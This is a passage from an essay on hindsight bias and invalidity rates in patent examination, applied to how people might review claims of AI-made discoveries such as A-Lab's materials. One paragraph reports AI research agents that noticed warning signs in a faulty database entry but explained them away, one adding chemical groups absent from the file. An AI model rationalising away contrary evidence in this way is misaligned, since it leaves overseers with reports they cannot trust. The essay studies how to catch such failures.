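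They then ran their own experiment on the problem of designing a cheap toothbrush that cleans between teeth as well as floss does and behind them as well as an ultrasonic brush does.

| What participants saw or did | Called the solution obvious |
|---|---|
| Read only the problem and the earlier devices | 48% |
| Also read the actual design | 70% |
| Read four possible designs, without knowing which was real | 38% |
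| Wrote down their own idea, then read the same four designs | 58% |

Lunney and Johnson reproduced Mandel's gap, finding a statistically significant rise from 48 to 70 percent. The gap disappeared when people saw the real design alongside three others. The alternatives may have reminded them that the inventor had a choice, but the order of the designs also mattered. Among people who wrote nothing first, 90 percent called the first design on the list obvious, compared with 38 percent for the real design, which was second.

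Lunney and Johnson focus on the last row. They expected that working on the problem would make students think more like skilled designers. Because the 58 percent result was statistically indistinguishable from the 70 percent among students who knew the answer, they argue that hindsight may make up for the students' lack of skill. But 58 is also about halfway between 48 and 70, and the group had only 50 people, so the experiment can't show whether working on the problem moves people toward the hindsight answer or leaves them near the foresight one.

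However, 13 of the 50 students couldn't think of a solution or left the space blank, and seven of those 13 still called the actual design obvious. This suggests that people can find a design obvious minutes after failing to come up with it, though the students weren't dental engineers and some may not have tried very hard.

### What is known about examiners

Examiners might do better than law students because they know the technology and have to write down their reasons. According to Zura's blog, examiners are slightly less biased than judges and jurors, by 0.2 standard deviations. However, Mandel's participants were mock jurors, so this figure doesn't come from a test of examiners.

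In *The Road Not Taken*, Tan (2023) argued that examiners will overestimate obviousness most when an inventor has entered an unfamiliar field. Such an inventor faces many possible paths with little guidance about which will work, and an examiner who knows which path succeeded will find it hard to see why the others once looked reasonable. Tan's evidence from records of real examinations supports this prediction. It includes cases where an examiner withdrew an obviousness rejection after the applicant objected. But an examiner can withdraw a rejection for other reasons, such as a shortage of time to defend it, so withdrawals are only a rough measure of mistakes.

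Mandel's *A Nonobvious Comparison* (2016) compared obviousness decisions at the patent office and in the federal courts. People in similar positions disagreed strikingly often. The data gave some possible support to the idea that technical training slightly reduces hindsight bias, but none to the idea that trained people are better at imagining the person of ordinary skill. The comparison is less reliable because the patent office and the courts handle different cases.

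Hindsight probably affects examiners too, though not necessarily as much as it affected Mandel's students. A direct test would be easy to design. The patent office could give two groups of examiners the same problem and prior art, and show the application to only one group.

### The legal remedies

Lawyers worried about hindsight bias long before psychologists measured it. The *Graham* questions make the reasoning behind an obviousness verdict easier to check, but the verdict is still a judgment call, because neither Congress nor the courts have ever defined "obvious".

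The Supreme Court may have relied on hindsight even in *Graham*. Graham had rearranged the parts of a plow so that it coped better with buried rocks. His lawyer argued that the new arrangement worked because the plow's shank could flex along its whole length. The Court replied that a skilled person, knowing that more flex would help, would immediately have seen what to do. Lunney and Johnson note that the Court was using Graham's own insight, that more flex would help, to find his invention obvious.

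The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that has heard most patent cases since 1982, added the suggestion test, or "teaching, suggestion or motivation" test. To combine two documents, an examiner had to identify something that would have led a skilled person to do so. Critics objected that people rarely write down what everyone in their field finds obvious. Defenders answered that the reason to combine the documents could be implicit in the problem or in what skilled people know.

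In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected rigid use of this test. A suggestion is still good evidence, but an examiner can also rely on common sense. IPWatchdog's *Hindsight Bias* (2021) makes fun of this with a "baa code", a bar code for sheep. The pun seems simple once you know it, but people struggled to find it even after being reminded of the noise sheep make.

Although the suggestion test made no difference to mock jurors, it may have influenced judges. Lunney and Johnson looked at cases that patent holders lost and counted how often obviousness was the reason. They used losses because parties adjust which cases they settle when the law changes, which can leave the overall success rate the same. Obviousness explained about 65 percent of losses from the 1940s to 1982, under 15 percent from 1984 to 2001, and under 5 percent in 2005. The share rose to nearly 20 percent after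 *KSR*. The Federal Circuit was also friendlier to patents in general, so the test can't explain all of the change. Still, a judge who must point to a reason for combining two documents has less freedom than a juror who has only been told that a reason is necessary. An overseer could require reviewers to cite such a reason in every obviousness rejection.

### Evidence from outside the invention

Another remedy is to look at how other people dealt with the problem the invention solves. In 1897, a court upheld a patent on a sewing-machine part that looked very simple in hindsight. Manufacturers had employed many skilled mechanics for 20 years, and none had thought of it.

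Such evidence is convincing only under certain conditions. Mandel argued in 2008 that a long-felt need counts when people had recognized the need, had enough time and resources to work on it, and were highly skilled by the standards of the field. Failed attempts by others are useful for similar reasons. Commercial success is less reliable because a product can sell well thanks to good marketing. Yet over an 18-month period, 33 percent of reported obviousness cases included evidence of commercial success, and only 12 percent included evidence that others had failed. Mock jurors who received outside evidence of this kind still showed hindsight bias.

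An overseer can apply the same conditions to AI discoveries. The non-sofic group meets them well, since specialists had known about the question for over 20 years and had good reasons to answer it. An Erdős problem open for longer may meet them less well if hardly anyone tried to solve it. A list of who worked on a problem and what they tried is therefore more informative than the number of years it has been open.

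The European Patent Office uses a more structured method called the problem-solution approach. The examiner chooses the closest earlier document, identifies what the invention adds to it, and works out the technical effect of the addition. The examiner then restates this effect as a problem, without hinting at the solution, and asks whether a skilled person *would* have solved it in the same way, not just whether they *could* have.

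For the light-up lure, the closest document is the patent on the rattling lure. The light makes the lure visible in dark water, so the problem is how to help fish find it there. Stating the problem as "how to put a light in a lure" would give the answer away. The examiner would next need a reason why a designer would have chosen the light from the night-float patent over, say, brighter paint.

This wording is a safeguard, but the examiner still chooses the closest document and writes the problem after reading the invention. There is little evidence on how well the method works. IPWatchdog found that only 45 of about 25,200 European decisions on obviousness contain the word "hindsight". The count is weak evidence that the problem is rare, because European decisions often call it "ex post facto analysis".

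### When the judge may already know the answer

A developer can control what an AI judge reads, which is impossible with a human examiner. Oppenheimer therefore proposes withholding the patent application so that the judge can't use it as a guide. If that isn't practical, Oppenheimer would instruct the judge to ignore the application. The first option is much better, because instructions to ignore an answer didn't work on Fischhoff's participants, and there is little reason to assume they work on a language model trained on human writing.

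Oppenheimer tried an AI system on one case, *Graham v. John Deere*, giving it the prior art as the courts had described it, the text of the patent application and a list of legal rules. The system "leaned to" finding the plow obvious, as the Supreme Court had. This shows that a model can produce a plausible answer, but it doesn't test whether AI avoids hindsight, because the input described the invention. *Graham* is also one of the best-known cases in patent law, so the model may have learned the verdict in training.

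Withholding the application from the AI judge wouldn't remove every clue either. Under Oppenheimer's proposal, a human examiner would still do the search. If the judge received only the lure patent and the float patent, it could probably guess the invention from the choice of documents.

Training data is a harder problem, because a judge trained on a discovery, or on later papers that explain it, may find the discovery easy to predict. Some earlier language models solved far more programming-contest problems published before their training cutoff than similar problems published after it, which suggests that they had memorized published solutions. An unpublished AI result is safer, but the judge could still have been trained on it if the same developer trained both systems on overlapping data.

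A developer can check whether a judge model is remembering answers by comparing its predictions for discoveries made before and after its training data ends. Suppose the judge predicts the key step in 60 percent of discoveries from the two years before that date, but in only 25 percent from the two years after. The later discoveries may be harder. To test this, the developer could give both sets to an older model whose training data ends before either period. If the older model scores 20 percent on both, the later discoveries are unlikely to be harder, and the judge probably remembered many of the earlier answers.

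The safest model for judging whether a particular result was obvious is one whose training ended before anyone found the result, because it can't have seen the answer in training. But an older model is usually weaker and may fail to predict steps that practitioners now find routine. A developer could use both the older model and a newer one that better represents current skill, then look closely at the cases where they disagree.

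Besides the concern about memory, models have also been poor at the judgment itself. Lim and colleagues built the PANORAMA dataset from 8,143 US examination records from 2015 to 2024. In one task, a model received a claim and the passages the examiner had compared it with, and had to choose between rejection for lack of novelty, rejection for obviousness and acceptance. The best model without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 45.4 out of 100, compared with 32.3 for random guessing. Most other models scored below or only slightly above random guessing.

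The models were much better at finding the relevant passage than at judging whether the claim was obvious. GPT-4o scored 63.3 when it had to choose which of five passages the examiner had cited, against 27.1 for guessing. On the final verdict, it mostly answered "obvious" when it had to reply at once and mostly accepted claims when it could reason first, so its verdicts depended too much on the prompt to be a measure of obviousness.

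Training on examiners' decisions raised three small models' scores to between 48 and 52 points. Some of this gain may come from the shortcut Knappich and colleagues found in the same data, where the wording of a claim reveals whether it was granted. No human examiners took the test, so nobody knows what a good score would be. The models are well over a year old, and newer ones may do better.

### When ordinary skill includes AI

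The person of ordinary skill becomes more capable as tools improve. A tackle designer can now ask a language model for 20 ways to make a lure visible in dark water, and a light will probably be on the list. Lemley and Durie argue that obviousness should depend on what skilled people and the market actually know and believe, not on a hypothetical world. If most people in a field use AI, a realistic standard should account for that.

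When judging whether a result was obvious, the overseer should consider only the AI tools that ordinary practitioners had before the result appeared, not an unreleased model inside one company. If the overseer used the discovery system as the standard, every output would look obvious, because the system produced it.

The number of attempts also matters. Suppose an ordinary tool has a 2 percent chance of finding a solution each time a practitioner runs it, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success is 18 percent with ten attempts and 87 percent with 100. The same result could therefore pass if the test allows ten attempts and fail if it allows 100. An overseer should set the number of attempts before the test, based on how many practitioners normally make.

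The practitioner must also be able to recognize the right answer. In mathematics, a proof checker can often pick a correct proof out of 100 attempts with little effort. In drug discovery, testing 100 compounds could take years, and knowing which one to test may be the real achievement, so a compound isn't obvious just because a model included it in a long list.

Examiners have always had to imagine the person of ordinary skill, which Mandel considers close to impossible for anyone outside the field. AI tools now let overseers give ordinary practitioners the problem and their usual tools and see what they produce.

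### Asking for predictions first

Such a test is part of a forecast-first procedure, in which reviewers predict the solution before they see it. It could work as follows.

1. Someone who won't judge the output writes down the problem without hinting at the solution.
2. A searcher who has seen only this description collects the earlier work. If an important document is missing, the searcher adds it along with several others on the same subject, so that it doesn't stand out.
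3. Each reviewer works alone, using ordinary tools, and lists the approaches they would try. They also estimate how likely each one is to succeed.
4. The reviewers submit their lists and can no longer change them.
5. The developer reveals the output, and another person compares it with the lists.
6. The reviewers decide whether the output was obvious and explain any conflict between this verdict and their predictions.

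If four of five reviewers suggested putting a light in the lure and expected it to work, that is good evidence that the idea was obvious. If none of them suggested it, a reviewer who later calls it obvious would need to explain why no one proposed it.

For complicated outputs, the developer can reveal the solution in stages. With the non-sofic group, specialists would first say how they would look for such a group. The developer would then reveal only the statement that connects the two older results and ask whether they could prove it. Fournier-Facio's assessment suggests that many would fail at the first stage and succeed at the second. This would show that the hard part was finding the statement, a difficulty that is easy to overlook after reading the whole proof.

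No one seems to have tested this whole procedure on patents or AI discoveries, but there is some evidence for parts of it. Mandel's participants gave very different answers when they hadn't seen the invention. Zhou found that an AI judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer first, although that was a test of correctness rather than obviousness. Conklin (2022), in *Mitigating Hindsight Bias*, found that a warning reduced the bias when people received it before the evidence, so its timing may matter. In most of the earlier successes in reducing the bias that Conklin describes, people wrote lists.

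In the toothbrush experiment, students who wrote down their own idea were more likely to call the real design obvious than students who saw the same four designs without writing anything, though the difference could be due to chance. Making people think about a problem may not change their verdict in the desired direction. Their written predictions should therefore count as evidence, not only as preparation for the verdict.

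But a missed prediction doesn't prove that a result was hard to find. Suppose a problem has 50 equally routine solutions, and each of five reviewers lists three at random. The chance that nobody lists the one the AI system chose is 73 percent. To catch routine results that reviewers missed, the developer can mix the output with other workable solutions and ask another group of reviewers which ones they consider routine.

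The procedure also fails when the main achievement was noticing the problem. Telling reviewers that a certain kind of lure loses fish at night may reveal most of the invention. The developer could instead start with a broader question, such as how to improve night fishing, and see whether anyone identifies the problem.

Finally, reviewers can make an uninformed prediction only once. The developer has to collect predictions before announcing a result, and needs new reviewers if the problem statement turns out to contain a hint. The procedure therefore takes a lot of effort and is best suited to outputs for which a mistake about obviousness would matter, such as those a developer wants to use as evidence of its system's abilities.

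### Errors in opposite directions

Hindsight makes good inventions look obvious, which pushes examiners toward false rejections, while time pressure pushes them toward false grants. Mandel's 2006 experiments suggested that the patent system may often apply the obviousness standard too strictly, but in 2008 he argued that the standard is so vague that it leads to too many patents.

Wrong rejections and wrong grants don't cancel out. Suppose 50 of 100 applications deserve a patent. Hindsight leads an examiner to reject 20 of the good ones, and lack of time leads the same examiner to grant 20 of the bad ones. The examiner grants 50 patents, which is the right number, so a manager who looked only at the grant rate would miss that 40 of the 100 decisions are wrong.

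Reducing one bias can also make the other error more common. With more time, the examiner might cut false grants from 20 to 10 but also reject more good inventions that look obvious only in hindsight, raising those mistakes from 20 to 25. Total errors would fall from 40 to 35, but five more deserving inventors would go without a patent. An overseer who gives reviewers more time should therefore spend some of it on collecting predictions, especially for results that experts tend to dismiss as easy once they have read them.

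## Reopening accepted results and counting how many fail

Suppose the angler patents the light-up lure and sues a tackle company for copying it. The examiner had about 17 hours for the whole application. The company, which could owe damages, can pay a search firm to spend several hundred hours looking through old catalogs. It can then present the results to a judge who had no part in the original decision. If the firm finds the same lure in one of the catalogs, the angler will probably lose the patent.

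Overseers of AI discovery systems can also reopen accepted results. They then have to work out what the failures they find imply about the results nobody has reopened.

### Four ways to attack a granted patent

| Route | Who can challenge | When | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal court | Usually a company accused of infringement | During the dispute | A judge or jury |
| Inter partes review | Anyone except the owner | From nine months after grant, but within a year of being sued | Three judges from the patent office's appeal board |
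| European opposition | Anyone except the owner | Within nine months of grant | Three examiners, at least two of them new to the case |
| German nullity suit | Almost anyone | After the period for opposition | Five judges, three of them with technical training |

Inter partes review is a US procedure in which a challenger asks the appeal board to cancel patent claims based on earlier patents and publications. The board "institutes" a case when it agrees to hear it. In Germany, a challenger can stay anonymous by having a patent attorney file the suit in their place, according to WIPO's *Patent invalidity proceedings and invalidity grounds*.

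All four routes add a motivated challenger, at least some new decision-makers and possibly a larger search budget. To find out what makes the difference in Germany, Henkel and Zischka (2015, *Why most patents are invalid*) interviewed 15 attorneys and judges, surveyed 320 practitioners, and analyzed every Federal Patent Court decision in a nullity suit from 2010 to 2012. The court disagreed with the patent office mainly because of new prior art, and much less because their standards differed.

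Larger challengers were also more likely to get a patent canceled completely. Henkel and Zischka used company size as a stand-in for money, but large companies may also choose their targets better. Still, the practitioners thought the challenger's budget mattered. A second review of an AI output will therefore probably catch more if the reviewer gets more hours to search than if a new person reads the same file.

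### Four failure rates from one count

The best-documented route is the US appeal board. USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics FY 26 Q2 Outcome Roundup* (2026) covers cases that ended between October 2025 and March 2026. The board found 3,001 claims unpatentable, meaning the office should not have granted them. The failure rate depends on which total number of claims this figure is divided by. The table also gives the rates for fiscal year 2025, from USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics 2025 End of Year Outcome Roundup* (2025).

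| Claims counted | October 2025 to March 2026 | Share unpatentable | Fiscal year 2025 | Share unpatentable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims in the challenged patents | 19,031 | 16% | 28,665 | 18% |
| Challenged claims | 15,481 | 19% | 22,524 | 22% |
| Claims in instituted cases | 6,116 | 49% | 10,767 | 47% |
| Claims with a final decision | 4,055 | 74% | 6,471 | 78% |

Most challenged claims never reached a final decision. In the later period, the office refused to hear challenges to 7,195 claims, and 1,932 claims dropped out before the office decided whether to hear the challenge. Another 1,666 dropped out after the office agreed to hear it, for example because the parties settled. Owners gave up 633 claims. If we count those as failures too, the failure rate among challenged claims rises from 19 to 23 percent.

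A company that expects a final decision can use the 74 percent figure to estimate its chances. For a patent owner who has just learned of a challenge, the 19 percent figure is closer to the relevant one. Neither figure measures the share of all granted patents that are invalid, because challengers bring so few patents before the board.

The table counts claims rather than patents, so a patent with 30 claims counts 30 times. The board issued 244 final decisions on petitions in those six months. It rejected every claim at issue in 149 of them (61 percent), some claims in 46 and none in 49.

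### Why the rate fell in 2025 and 2026

The share of challenged claims that the board found unpatentable fell from 22 to 19 percent, but this isn't evidence that patents improved. The rate is the share of challenged claims in instituted cases multiplied by the share of those claims found unpatentable.

Fiscal year 2025: 47.8% × 46.9% = 22.4%

October 2025 to March 2026: 39.5% × 49.1% = 19.4%

The whole decline came from the office hearing fewer cases, since the second factor rose slightly. If it had stayed at 46.9 percent, the overall rate would have fallen further, to 18.5 percent.

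The office had changed its policy in March 2025, when it began deciding separately whether to turn a petition away for reasons other than its merits, such as a court case about the same patent. In October 2025 the director, John Squires, took over all decisions on whether to institute reviews. IPWatchdog's *USPTO Stats Show IPR Institution Rate Has Plummeted by 43%* (2026) reports that the institution rate fell from about 65 percent in October 2024 to about 37 percent in February 2026. The rate was lower still in August 2025, at 20 percent, according to Johnson's *PTAB Statistics Through Two Months of FY 2026*.

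USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics June 2026* (2026) reports that from October 2025 to June 2026, the office denied 407 petitions at its discretion and 102 on the merits. When it considered the merits, it instituted review in 75 percent of cases, up from 66 percent in fiscal year 2025, so the challenges it considered were apparently no weaker than before.

The number of petitions also dropped, from 1,433 in fiscal year 2025 to 395 in the next nine months. If companies with doubtful cases stopped filing first, the success rate among the remaining challenges would rise, again without any change in the patents. A final decision usually comes about a year after the office agrees to hear a case, so most of the final decisions in the table are from cases it accepted before the policy took full effect.

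The first figure may soon rise again. In *Returning Merits-Based Considerations to PTAB*, Squires and Duffy (2026) told the board's judges that, starting November 16, 2026, the judges would decide on the merits whether to institute cases. They also report that discretionary refusals fell from about 60 percent of petitions in June 2025 to 15 percent in September 2026, and attribute the drop to parties adapting to the new policy.

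Patent disputes may not decrease when the patent office conducts fewer reviews. Law360's *New Patent Suits Surge As PTAB Challenges Get Tougher* reports that owners filed more patent suits in 2025 than in any other year of the past decade. Attorneys thought the policy that made challenges tougher was a likely cause, though the timing alone can't show that.

An AI developer could produce a similar decline in its error rate by closing most error reports unread. It should publish how many reports it received, investigated and confirmed, so that others can see if this is happening.

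### Results from the courts

*Our Divided Patent System* (Allison, Lemley and Schwartz, 2015) studied US patent lawsuits filed in 2008 and 2009. Lemley and Schwartz, both experienced patent litigators, spent several hundred hours reading the court records themselves. GAO cites the study as finding that courts hold about 40 percent of challenged patents invalid.

The study covered only lawsuits with a summary judgment ruling, a trial or an appeal, so it left out the many that settled earlier. The 40 percent is therefore more comparable to the board's 74 percent than to its 19 percent. The remaining gap may exist because the board screens out weak challenges before starting a review, because courts require stronger proof, or because the board's figure counts claims while the court figure counts patents.

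German courts cancel more patents. In Henkel and Zischka's data, the Federal Patent Court declared 45 percent of patents completely invalid and another 33 percent partly invalid. Bardehle (2016), a law firm, reports similar figures overall, but for software and telecommunications it reports 58 percent completely invalid, 30 percent partly invalid and 12 percent valid.

Partial invalidity is hard to score because its effect depends on which feature the court adds to the claim. The owner loses almost nothing if every product on the market has that feature anyway, but loses the dispute if the accused product lacks it. Henkel and Zischka count each partial result as half a defeat, which puts the owners' loss rate at 62 percent.

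Historically, the European Patent Office has revoked very roughly a third of the patents opposed there, narrowed another third and left the rest unchanged. These challenges come soon after grant, often before anyone knows whether the patent will be valuable.

### Which patents reach a decision

Patents that reach a court decision aren't typical, but it isn't obvious whether they are stronger or weaker than the rest. USPTO officials told GAO that accused companies often take a license when a patent is strong and go to court when it is weak. This would make the invalidity rate higher in court than among all patents.

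Settlements can have the opposite effect. Henkel, in a talk abstract also titled *Why most patents are invalid*, points out that fewer than half of German nullity suits end in a decision, and that the suits that reach one involve stronger patents. An owner who expects to lose has good reason to offer a cheap license before the court rules.

George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued more generally in 1984 that both sides settle when they can see who will win, so the cases that go to trial are the close ones. In the extreme case, each side wins about half of all trials, regardless of the law or the quality of the patents.

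The share of decided cases in which a court cancels the patent indicates little about how many patents are invalid. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patents are invalid. Challengers attack 60 of the invalid patents and 14 of the valid ones, and the owners of 30 invalid patents settle. The court decides the other 44 cases correctly and cancels 30 patents, or 68 percent. Now suppose 700 of 1,000 patents are invalid. Challengers attack 100 patents at random, 70 of them invalid, and the owners of six invalid ones settle. The court again decides correctly and cancels 64 of the remaining 94 patents, which is also 68 percent, although more than twice as many patents are invalid.

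Henkel and Zischka tried to correct for these effects by modeling which patents reach a decision. They estimate that if challengers attacked randomly chosen German patents, courts would find about 47 percent completely invalid and about 82 percent at least partly invalid. Both figures are slightly higher than the rates in real decisions. Their interviews and survey led to the same conclusion.

IPKat's *Are most patents in Germany valid after all?* (2016) describes an objection by the patent attorney Aloys Hüttermann that only about half of the companies accused of infringement in Germany attack the patent's validity. If the other half don't attack it because the patent is valid, and about 20 percent of the attacked patents survive intact, then around 60 percent of litigated patents are valid. That estimate is too high, because a company may have other reasons not to attack, such as having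 a strong argument that its product doesn't infringe or being unable to afford a second lawsuit.

The German estimate is a reason to doubt that courts see only the worst patents. But it extrapolates to patents that nobody has ever wanted to challenge, and the 82 percent includes many that would lose only part of their scope. The estimate also measures how patents would do against a challenger who can afford a long search. An examiner who misses a document in 20 hours hasn't necessarily done a poor job, even if a company can find it in 500.

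The economists Mark Schankerman and Florian Schuett built a model of patent examination, fees and court challenges and fitted it to US data. In their simulations, almost half of patents went to inventions that didn't need the incentive of a patent. This is a different failure from legal invalidity, so the figure doesn't contradict the German one. In their model, even perfect courts can't fix poor examination, because courts rule only on the patents that somebody challenges.

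### When the second decision is wrong

A court may cancel a patent even though the examiner made no mistake. In 2007, *KSR v. Teleflex* made it easier to show that an invention was obvious, so a court in 2008 could have canceled a patent that an examiner had properly granted in 2005, based on the same documents.

The second decision can also be wrong. When the German Federal Patent Court canceled a patent and the owner appealed, the higher court restored the patent in full in 24.75 percent of cases and in part in another 19.8 percent, according to Bardehle. Owners presumably appeal when they think they have a good chance, so the error rate among all cancellations is probably lower.

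In the US, the appeals court seems to agree with the board more often. Rice (2026), in *Federal Circuit PTAB Appeal Statistics for December 2025 February 2026*, reports that the court upheld the board on every issue in 14 cases, or about 82 percent, in December 2025. However, the court defers to the board on questions of fact, so it may uphold a decision it would not have made itself.

A second reviewer's mistakes make up a larger share of reversals when the first review let fewer flawed results through. Suppose an overseer has accepted 100 results, 20 of them flawed, and a second reviewer judges each result correctly 90 percent of the time. On average, the second reviewer reverses 18 flawed results and 8 sound ones, so about 31 percent of the reversals are mistakes. If only 5 of the 100 results are flawed, the reviewer reverses an average of 4.5 flawed results and 9.5 sound ones, and about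 68 percent of the reversals are mistakes.

The overseer should record the reason for each reversal. If the second reviewer found an earlier paper, the search needs improvement. If the standard changed, the first reviewer may have done nothing wrong. If two reviewers read the same evidence differently, it isn't clear which was mistaken, and a third opinion may be worth getting.

### How much weight the first decision should get

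US courts presume that a granted patent is valid. In *Microsoft v. i4i* (2011), the Supreme Court confirmed that a challenger must prove invalidity by "clear and convincing evidence", which means showing that it is highly probable. The appeal board requires only a "preponderance of the evidence", which means showing that invalidity is more likely than not. The Court added that a judge may tell jurors when a challenger has evidence that the patent office never considered, since such evidence can make the burden easier to meet.

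Schwartz and Seaman (2013), in *Standards of Proof in Civil Litigation*, tested whether these instructions affect decisions. They recruited 500 members of the US public online and gave them a short description of a dispute over a three-layer golf ball, based on a real case in which two juries had reached opposite verdicts. The challenger had found an earlier patent that the examiner hadn't seen, on a similar ball. All participants read the same facts and arguments, but each received one of three instructions at random.

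| Instruction | Called the patent invalid |
|---|---|
| Clear and convincing evidence | 27.1% |
| Clear and convincing evidence, plus a reminder about the new evidence | 43.6% |
| More likely than not | 38.3% |

The first group differs from each of the other two by a statistically significant amount, but those two don't differ significantly from each other, so the reminder may have canceled the whole effect of the higher standard. Microsoft lost its case, but the Court's concession may have given it most of what it wanted.

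The participants decided alone after about 17 minutes, whereas real jurors hear days of testimony and discuss the case. An earlier pilot with 150 law students found no effect. Schwartz and Seaman suspect the pilot was too small, though the students may also have differed from the public.

Studies of real cases have found a smaller effect. Patently-O's *Investigating Patent Law's Presumption of Validity* (2010) summarizes a review by Etan Chatlynne, who concluded that the standard made no difference in 38 of 45 appeals court rulings on invalidity. A later study by Chatlynne and colleagues compared cases from 1966 to 1982 with cases from 2008 to 2010. Challengers with new evidence won 32 percent of the time under the lower standard and 34 percent under the higher one. But jury trials became much more common between the two periods, and other rules changed. The experiment is better evidence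 of the instruction's effect because it varied only the instruction.

An overseer can derive a standard from the costs of the two errors. Let *p* be the probability that an accepted result is flawed, *K* the harm from keeping a flawed result and *W* the harm from withdrawing a sound one. Withdrawal is the better choice when *p* × *K* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, which means when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *K*).

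If keeping a flawed result and withdrawing a sound one are equally harmful, the threshold for withdrawal is a 50 percent chance of a flaw, the same as the board's standard. If keeping a flawed result is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 10 percent. One result can have different thresholds for different actions. A 10 percent chance of a flaw might be enough for a developer to stop using a result in training, but not enough to justify a public retraction.

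The first decision is already part of the evidence for *p*. It should count for a lot if the first reviewer spent weeks on the relevant question, and for little if the challenger has a document the reviewer never saw. Second reviewers who are also told to presume that the result is sound would be counting the first decision twice.

### A-Lab and GNoME

The best-known case of reopened AI discoveries comes from A-Lab, a robotic materials science laboratory in Berkeley, California. Its software chooses a recipe for a target compound, robots mix and heat the powders, and other software identifies the product from how it scatters X-rays. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

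Leeman and colleagues reexamined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the 41 compounds were new. The main problem was disorder. In a predicted crystal, each element occupies its own positions, but in a real sample two elements may share the same positions at random. By their analysis, about two-thirds of the compounds were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted crystals. Chemists had already reported most of the others.

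In 2026 the A-Lab team (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) published an *Author Correction*. They reanalyzed the X-ray data by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes, while the other four were inconclusive. They also removed one compound because it had been included in the software's training data by mistake. They explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science, and replaced "novel" with "inorganic" in the title.

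Both sides could be mostly right, because they were counting different things. The correction counts partly disordered versions of a target as successes, so A-Lab may have made 36 of its 57 remaining targets without discovering any new material. Szymanski and colleagues' defense is reasonable for a claim about automated synthesis, but it doesn't support the original claim about novelty, which most readers would have taken from the title.

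The critics in this dispute used different expertise to interpret the same measurements and searched the literature again, but ran no experiments of their own. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, similarly points out that a robotic laboratory can't detect a failure that none of its instruments measure.

People often confuse A-Lab with GNoME, an AI system from Google DeepMind that predicted about 380,000 stable crystals in 2023. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's predictions and found little evidence that they were new, credible and useful all at once. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that this criticism is about predicted crystals, whereas the A-Lab dispute is about samples made in a laboratory. The A-Lab correction therefore doesn't resolve the criticism of GNoME.

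### Testing a list of predictions

Critics chose A-Lab and GNoME because they were famous, so these cases can't show how often such claims fail. Testing each prediction on a list is more informative.

In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly stable. They melted the elements together with an electric arc and compared each product with the predicted structure, and the success rate depends on how success is defined.

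| What counts as a success | Successes out of 34 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A new compound with the structure predicted by the database it came from | 2 | 6% |
| A new compound with a structure that any of the databases predicted | 3 | 9% |
| Any compound with a predicted structure, including known ones | 6 | 18% |
| The same, plus disordered versions | 16 | 47% |

The loosest definition, which is close to the one in the A-Lab correction, gives a rate about eight times as high as the strictest. A developer who announces a success rate should therefore choose the definition before running the tests.

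Even these careful testers had trouble judging novelty. They found only in a later, more thorough search that three of the compounds they had made were already in the literature. One was in a standard crystal database, but another database still labeled it as theoretical.

Di Gianluca and colleagues' results don't measure AI's failure rate, because the databases grew largely out of conventional physics calculations. AI does now add many candidates, and it reduces the resources needed to evaluate them. Some of the missing compounds might also form by a slower method than arc melting.

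Other tests had very different results. Gautier and colleagues made 15 of the 16 new compounds they attempted, all from one well-understood chemical family. Narayan and colleagues attempted 15 sulfides and selenides and made none. An overseer should therefore be wary of applying a success rate from one family of materials to another.

AI agents can do some of this checking, but they may explain away the problems they find. *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) describes agents that searched a shared database and favored a material with a defective entry. At least ten agents recorded warning signs, such as exposed copper atoms and a very low density, but treated them as reasons for the material's exceptional performance. One correctly calculated that the copper atoms had an unbalanced charge of +8, then balanced it with chemical groups that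 weren't in the file. None of them rejected the material. Adding more agents of the same kind would not have helped much, because they would all have relied on the same faulty entry.

Mathematics has no comparable test yet. Three of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, or 0.4 percent, were withdrawn early on, but nobody knows how many of the others an outside expert had read closely by then, so the true error rate could be much higher.

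### Who may challenge a result

An AI developer should let almost anyone challenge an accepted result, because the person with the decisive evidence may be a retired specialist or an employee of a competitor. It should also accept anonymous challenges, as Germany in effect does, since a junior researcher may not want to accuse a powerful company under their own name.

If accepted results can be reopened, challengers may attack the same one repeatedly. C4IP's *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB* (2026) cites a USPTO study in which 54 percent of petitions for inter partes review were one of several against the same patent. C4IP, which lobbies for stronger patent rights, emphasizes the cost to small companies. An owner who wins against one challenger still has to face the next, because the decision binds only the losing challenger and its close associates.

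An owner who sues ten companies over one patent should expect several of them to challenge it, so these numbers don't prove harassment. But repeated challenges do endanger sound results, just as repeated submissions help flawed results get accepted. If each independent challenge has a 5 percent chance of wrongly overturning a result, ten challenges have about a 40 percent chance of overturning it.

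The simplest protection is to require each new challenge to present evidence or an argument that earlier reviewers haven't considered. This is better than a fixed limit on the number of challenges, which a developer could use up by arranging a few weak ones from friends. The proposed US rule to limit repeated challenges is still contested. McDermott (2026), in *Innovation Alliance Pushes for Trump Admin to Finalize Proposed PTAB Changes*, reported in October 2026 that the patent office had not finalized the rule a year after proposing it.

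One group should decide whether to hear a challenge and another whether it succeeds, because the first group will already have said that the challenge looks promising and might find it awkward to change its mind. From November 2026, the US board will assign new judges to each case once it agrees to hear it.

### Who pays

Because a correction benefits everyone, challengers need help with the cost. *Patent Invalidity Versus Noninfringement* (2013) proposes letting a company that gets a patent canceled recover part of the cost from its competitors. AI results often have no such competitors, or have too many users to identify, so it is more practical for the developer to pay.

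The developer could pay challengers a reward for each confirmed flaw. Suppose a serious attempt costs a challenger $5,000 and has a 10 percent chance of finding a flaw. The reward must then be at least $50,000 to make the attempt worthwhile. For 100 such results, the developer would expect to pay ten rewards, or $500,000, which is also what it would cost to hire someone to check all 100.

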